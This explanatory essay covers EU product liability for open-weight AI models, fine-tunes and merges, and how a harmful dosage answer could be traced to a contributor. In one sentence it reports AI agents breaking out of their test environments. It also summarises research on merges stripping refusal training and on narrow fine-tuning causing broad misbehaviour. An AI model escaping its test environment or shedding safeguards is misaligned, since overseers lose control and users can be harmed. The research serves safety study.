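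Gomes reads the directive as applying fully to open-weight models that companies distribute as part of a commercial offering. That seems the better view where the free download and the paid service are parts of one business plan, but the CJEU may have to decide. Until it does, an injured person who sues a base developer will have to argue about the developer's business model before arguing that the AI model was defective.

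### Licences that restrict use

Many open-weight licences also don't match the preamble's description of free and open-source software, which refers to licences that give "anyone" the freedom to run and change the software. A ban on medical advice, as in some OpenRAIL licences, limits that freedom, as does requiring large companies to get separate permission. Willison (2025) points out in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* that the Llama licence doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, the standard most programmers use. The Commission accepts some safety restrictions when it applies the AI Act's open-source rules, but the PLD doesn't make the same allowance.

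It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that if the AI Act requires a model to come with its training data to be open source, most current open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, don't qualify. The CRA draft's reasoning suggests that weights could be enough. It requires source code to be open because people can't practically modify software without it, and people regularly modify weights without the training data.

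A private person who shares an adapter under OpenRAIL for no gain is outside the PLD even without the open-source label, because the directive covers only products that someone places on the market or puts into service in the course of a commercial activity. The label matters more to a company. If its licence isn't open source, it can't rely on the preamble's favourable treatment of repositories and would have to explain why a business that gives away a product under its own brand isn't acting commercially.

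### When there is nobody to sue

Suppose someone downloads the merged model to a laptop, runs it with a free program and asks it how much medicine to give an elderly parent. The parent takes the dose and is injured. No app company is involved, and the hobbyist and the merge operator are probably exempt. To hold the base developer liable under the PLD, the parent would have to show that the developer's free release was commercial and that the base model was defective. If the defect came from the merge, the parent may have no claim under the directive.

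If the app company is insolvent, an injured user is in nearly the same position as one with no defendant. The company is liable but can't pay, and the developers of the free components don't take on its liability for them. A national compensation scheme, where one exists, might help. Health and social security systems also still apply, so in many countries the user's main uncompensated losses would be lost income and pain and suffering rather than hospital bills.

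If the app company is outside the EU, it remains liable, but a judgment against it may be hard to enforce. If it also has no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the PLD lets the user sue a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching the product, but no company does this for an app. An app store might count as a distributor and be liable if it couldn't name its supplier or a responsible business in the EU. But a user who reached the service through the company's own website may have no importer, representative or distributor to sue.

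The AI Act could widen this gap. The PLD's definition of an authorised representative seems broad enough to include the one that foreign model providers must appoint under the Act, but most open-source providers are exempt from that duty. If a foreign base developer's free release counted as commercial under the PLD, the developer could therefore be liable, but the user might have no one in the EU to sue.

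### What national fault law offers

The PLD leaves other national claims intact, including claims for breach of contract and for carelessness. The CRA draft notes in a footnote that the makers of source code may be liable under national tort law even where the PLD doesn't apply. Tort law covers harm between people whether or not they have a contract, and most tort claims require the injured person to prove fault. When the Commission proposed reform in 2022, it explained that victims would have to prove "a wrongful action or omission by a person who caused the damage", in a passage quoted by Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive*. It added that AI's complexity and opacity can make this very difficult.

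Such a claim looks weak against the hobbyist, who made a friendly companion and had little reason to expect that anyone would use it to choose a dose. The merge operator is more exposed because the operator deliberately combined that companion with a medical model. If the operator's page recommended the merge for health questions and the operator had never tested it on any, a court could well find the operator careless. A clear warning against medical use would make the claim harder to win. To succeed against the base developer, the user would need evidence of something like a known dosage error that the company ignored.

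The main obstacle to an ordinary fault claim is evidence. In a claim under the EU Product Liability Directive (PLD), a court can order the defendant to disclose documents and can presume a defect or a causal link when proof is excessively difficult. Those rules don't apply to a fault claim, so the user has to rely on national procedural rules.

Someone who runs the model at home may also be bound by the licence's limit on liability because, unlike the app company's user, they downloaded the model and may have accepted the licence. The PLD's ban on such limits applies only to liability under the PLD. The limit may still be unenforceable under national law, for example after gross negligence. EU rules on unfair consumer terms are less likely to help, because they protect consumers from businesses, not from other private individuals. The elderly parent never accepted the licence, so the limit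 shouldn't bind them.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

The Commission proposed the AI liability directive on 28 September 2022, alongside the new PLD, to make these fault claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. A study for the Parliament in September 2024 recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and eventually turning it into a regulation on all software.

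In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports. That May, the Parliament's consumer affairs committee rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The withdrawal became official in October. In December the Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge it in court, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records. Each country's law therefore still governs fault claims over AI, as Baker McKenzie notes.

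The dispute returned in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI companies to the makers of exploding phone chargers, who have to pay for the damage, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which aren't yet in force.

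Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said that national governments had been very reluctant and that the AI Act and the PLD already cover certain aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Benifei is right about the Act, so the PLD is Síkela's stronger reply. It also answers much of the charger comparison, because a company that sells a dangerous AI product is already liable much as a charger maker is. But the PLD doesn't help people whose losses it excludes, or people injured by exempt software.

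The directive had support beyond the left. Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP who led the Parliament's work on it, argued that companies would benefit if one law replaced 27 national ones, as Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Green MEP Lagodinsky, in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, also predicted fragmentation without the directive. Some in industry hoped instead that dropping it would tidy up a patchwork of AI rules. In November 2026, Renew Europe recalled in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* that the Commission had promised to assess whether a new proposal was warranted.

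The 2022 text would have helped the elderly parent only a little. The parent would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, and the power to order disclosure covered only high-risk systems. A free general-purpose merge may not count as one. A new law would help people in this position more if it dealt directly with free releases.

### Whether the exemption should stay

People who publish free software have a strong case for keeping their exemption from liability. *Open source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, argues that the idea of a manufacturer fits badly with shared work that is often done by volunteers and always offered without a warranty. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* adds that broad liability would favour closed models, because developers of open ones can't see or control what others do with them. In most cases the exemption also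 leaves the cost with the app company, which can insure against it more easily than a hobbyist can.

That defence works only if a business uses the model. When people run free models at home, the exemption leaves the loss with whoever is injured, including relatives who never chose the risk. In *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, asked lawmakers to include open-source AI in the liability rules whether or not it was commercial. This would give the elderly parent more people to sue, though hobbyists could rarely pay and might stop publishing.

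Gomes describes a policy analysis by Wong for the R Street Institute that proposes, as a compromise, broad liability protection for developers of lower-risk open models, such as educational tools. By implication, developers of riskier models would get less. The hobbyist could then share a bedtime-story companion with little legal risk, while the merge operator would have a reason to test a medical model before uploading it. The compromise would be harder to apply to a base model, because people can use the same model for education or for medical advice.

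## Whether a fault can be traced to one contributor

Most ways of dividing responsibility require someone to establish where a harmful answer came from. The injured user often does not need to know, because the app company owes full compensation whoever caused the fault. But the app company needs to know to recover a share from anyone else, as does an earlier contributor to defend itself, and the user if the app company is insolvent. The leaked diagnosis is usually easier to trace than the wrong dose, because the clinic can check the diagnosis against its letters, while the dose could have come from any of the five contributors.

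### Asking every model the same question

The simplest method is to give each model in the chain the user's question and see where the wrong answer first appears. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base version of a model for this purpose.

In the running example, an investigator would test the base model, the clinic's fine-tune, the base model with the hobbyist's adapter, the merge and the app. The wording and settings have to be the same each time, and the investigator has to repeat the question because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers, 100 repetitions have a 37% chance of missing the error, while 1,000 will almost certainly catch it. These invented results show what different sources of error might look like:

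| Source of the error | Base | Clinic's fine-tune | Base with adapter | Merge | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's training text | 30% | 31% | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Patient letters | 1% | 30% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Companion adapter | 1% | 1% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| The combination | 1% | 1% | 1% | 30% | 30% |
| App company's settings | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 30% |

The case in the last row could arise if the app company gave the model hidden instructions, such as to always name a definite dose. The investigator therefore needs those instructions and the user's whole conversation, because small differences matter. Hacker and Holweg cite a study in which redundant wording in the question made a model's answers much worse.

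When only the merge makes the error, the investigator can rebuild it with one parent left out. Suppose the base model errs in 1% of answers. Adding half of the clinic's changes raises this to 2%, and adding half of the hobbyist's raises it to 3%. If the two effects added up, the merge would err in about 4% of answers. If it errs in 30%, the other 26 percentage points come from combining the two sets of changes.

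In that case, both fine-tunes helped to cause the injury, but neither gave dangerous answers by itself. The person who merged them is the obvious one to hold responsible, because they made and published the first model with the fault. A claimant could still argue that one of the original fine-tunes was defective, because the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires courts assessing a product to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. People who upload fine-tunes to a model-sharing site can expect others to merge them, though they can hardly expect every possible combination.

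### Faults that appear only after merging

Researchers have produced faults of this kind. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. One graded medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness and was right 77% of the time. The other refused 88% of harmful requests worded to get past its safeguards. They merged the two in equal shares, using each of four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of the harmful requests but graded at most 12.9% of the medical ones correctly, which is worse than guessing.

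The two models were merged in equal shares but did not have equal influence. In every layer, the refusal model's changes to the weights were four to five times as large as the grading model's. The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, but this only partly explained the imbalance. When the researchers retrained it on the same number of examples as the grading model, three of the four merging methods still produced merges with a grading accuracy of at most 10.5%. The fourth method's merge reached 20% but refused only 29% of the harmful requests.

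Something similar could happen when the merge operator sets both λs to 0.5. If the hobbyist's adapter changed the weights much more than the clinic's fine-tune, the companion's habit of reassuring people could override any caution about doses that the clinic's model had learned. However, the experiment covered only one pair of fine-tunes on one small model, and *MergeBench* (2025) found that merging tends to work better on stronger base models.

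In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight adapters, each trained for a different task. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. The choice of tasks affected performance far more than the merging method did.

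Comparing the weights hardly helped to predict which merges would fail. Differences in how the fine-tunes represented text internally, as long lists of numbers, were a better predictor. Cao and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that averaging can't preserve representations that are too far apart. In the simplest case, if two models represent the same text as values a distance Δ apart, the best compromise is the midpoint, which is still Δ/2 from each. To know whether a merge is safe, an operator therefore has to test the merge itself.

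Merging often does little harm to general ability. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks, including medical exam questions. Most methods produced models that scored about as well as the base, and the most reliable method improved on the base by less than 1% on average. But a merged model can match its base on exam questions and still lose the caution that one of its parent models had learned.

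A merged model can also lose some of its safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging chat models with the base models they came from lowered their scores on a test of toxic language but barely changed their hazardous knowledge. According to the paper, such a merge is at least as safe as a base model that is already public. That would be a weak defence for a merge operator, because the PLD's standard is the safety the public may expect of this product, and the existence of a more dangerous one doesn't lower that standard.

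In most of these faults, the merged model can no longer do something a parent model could. There is less evidence that merging creates new abilities. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tried to use merging to reproduce an ability that was strong in a model trained on two tasks together but weak in models trained on each task separately. The jointly trained model succeeded 23.7% of the time, and no merge of the separate models exceeded 12.6%. So if a merged model recommends a dangerous dose and its parents don't, the merge is more likely to have removed a safeguard than to have introduced a new medical error.

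### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on narrow fine-tuning suggest that an investigator should not clear the hobbyist just because the adapter has nothing to do with medicine. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance, made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models with narrow medical, financial and sports fine-tuning misbehaved in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers to questions outside those fields.

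The effect depends on the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations, and only one showed significant broad misbehaviour, in 18% of answers. The clinic's letters presumably contain mostly sound medicine, so a few outdated doses are much less likely to have this effect. Friendly small talk in the hobbyist's data is also unlikely to cause it, unless it includes a lot of reckless advice.

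Merging can hide this kind of fault. Zhou and Rodolà merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Merged in equal shares, they kept over 90% of the broad misbehaviour that both parents had. When the researchers replaced the financial adapter with a harmless one, about 1% remained. When the harmless adapter's share was only 40%, one medical model kept 10% of its broad misbehaviour but 37% of its bad medical advice. An operator who tested that merge only on general questions would think the fault was almost gone. The researchers merged only adapters, so the figures might differ for a full fine-tune like the clinic's.

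### Finding the parents

An investigator can compare the models only after identifying them. Many uploaders on Hugging Face name no parent models, and some name the wrong ones, so the investigator may have to work out the ancestry from the files.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model and reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a file of roughly 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, and it identified all 13 parents correctly. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be almost 3%. The tool can't detect a model trained on another model's answers, because the two share no weights. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can also defeat most of its checks.

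If the app company won't reveal which model it uses, the investigator can examine only the app's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. It gives a suspected descendant and several possible parents the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test names a model as a parent only if it matches the suspected descendant significantly more often than unrelated models do. On collections with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

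Such error rates are low enough to decide whom to investigate, but too high to decide whom to hold liable without other evidence. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent medical models may give similar answers because both cover medicine. They also considered only original pre-trained models as possible parents, so the test as they ran it would lead to the base developer, not the clinic.

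Other people must also be able to check the result. Bin Adil and Aamir describe a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived a model from Alibaba's Qwen. The two models' weights showed a correlation of 0.927, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could repeat it.

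### What the injured user has to prove

Under Article 10 of the PLD, the user must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A user who sues the app company doesn't have to show which contributor introduced the defect. The directive also makes the proof easier in two ways.

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The user must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A saved copy of the conversation, medical records and a pharmacist's statement about the correct dose should be enough. The user could then ask for the name of the model, the app's hidden instructions, test results and any earlier complaints. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require a party to present complicated evidence in an understandable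 form. The defendant can also request evidence from the user, such as the rest of the conversation.

Article 10 also requires courts to presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

- **The product was defective** if the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
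- **The defect caused the damage** if the user has established the defect and the damage is typical of it, as poisoning is of an excessive dose.
- **Either or both** if, even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, for example, and the user shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Recommending ten times the safe dose might count as an obvious malfunction, but recommending slightly too much for a patient with weak kidneys probably wouldn't. For the smaller error, the user could point out that nobody can find a dose by inspecting 8 billion weights, and then use repeated tests to show that a defect is likely. If the user proves that one copy of the merge is defective, others injured by identical copies may not need to prove it again, because the preamble to the European Union's directive says that courts should be able to treat a product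 as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective.

These rules help less against the earlier contributors. A component maker is liable only if its component made the finished product defective. Article 10 lets courts presume that a defect caused the damage, but it doesn't mention presuming that a component's defect made the product defective. A court might extend the presumption to cover this. Otherwise, the user would need something like the comparison tests to succeed against the clinic. The app company would probably be in a similar position after paying the user, because national law governs its claim for a share.

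Contributors can use the same tests in their defence. The base developer could run its released version 1,000 times and show that it almost always gives the right dose, which is good evidence that the defect probably didn't exist at release. The clinic could do the same with its fine-tune. If only the merge fails, the operator can't use this defence and would need another, such as having released the merge non-commercially.

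### Contributors who kept no records

Suppose the tests point to the adapter, but the hobbyist has deleted the training conversations and never wrote down the settings. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a court can't order the hobbyist to produce files that no longer exist. It probably couldn't presume a defect because the files are missing, either, although national rules may penalise someone who destroys evidence on purpose. The PLD's exemption for non-commercial open-source software probably protects the hobbyist from the claim anyway.

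Having no test records can both help and hurt a commercial defendant. A clinic that kept its test results may have to hand over a document showing that it knew about the dosage error, while a contributor that never tested has nothing to hand over, which seems to reward carelessness. But a commercial defendant has to prove its own defences, which is harder without records, and the lack of records may help the user show that the user's own case is excessively difficult to prove.

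An investigator can establish that the error first appears with the adapter as long as the published files survive, even if the training data is lost. The training conversations would help show why the error arose and whether the hobbyist should have noticed it, which matters mainly in an ordinary claim for carelessness.

### Keeping copies, joint testing and a register

Hacker and Holweg propose three measures that would make tracing easier: keeping base versions, testing base and modified models jointly, and creating a database of models and modifications.

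The cheapest way to keep a fault traceable is to store a copy of each model involved. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so an operator could fit the base model, both parent models and the merged model on an ordinary memory stick. However, a licence or a data protection authority may require people to delete the copies. A patient whose records were used to fine-tune a clinic's model may want that model deleted, while a user injured by the merged model needs it as evidence. A court-appointed expert could keep a copy offline, if the law allowed it for that purpose.

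Under the proposal for joint testing, the base developer would run standard tests and publish the results, and whoever modified the model would test it for its intended use. A popular base model has far too many derivatives for its developer to work directly with everyone who modifies it, so it would be more realistic for base developers to publish their test questions for others to rerun. Running 1,000 questions on four small models costs little, but someone qualified has to decide which doses are dangerous. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for both sides, partly because regulation can burden small developers disproportionately.

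A compulsory register would be the most ambitious measure. Uploaders would have to name their models' parents, and the site could check their answers with an ancestry tool. At two minutes each, checking all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers 40 days. But even if only one result in a thousand were wrong, the site would make about 2,900 mistakes, some of them false accusations. Some hobbyists would probably stop publishing if they also had to give their own names.

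A smaller requirement that applied only to merges would provide much of the benefit. The operator would list the exact version of each parent, the merging method and the λs. Many operators already have this information in the short settings file their merging software uses. With that file and copies of the parents, an investigator could rebuild the merge, leave out one parent at a time and see when the wrong dose disappears.
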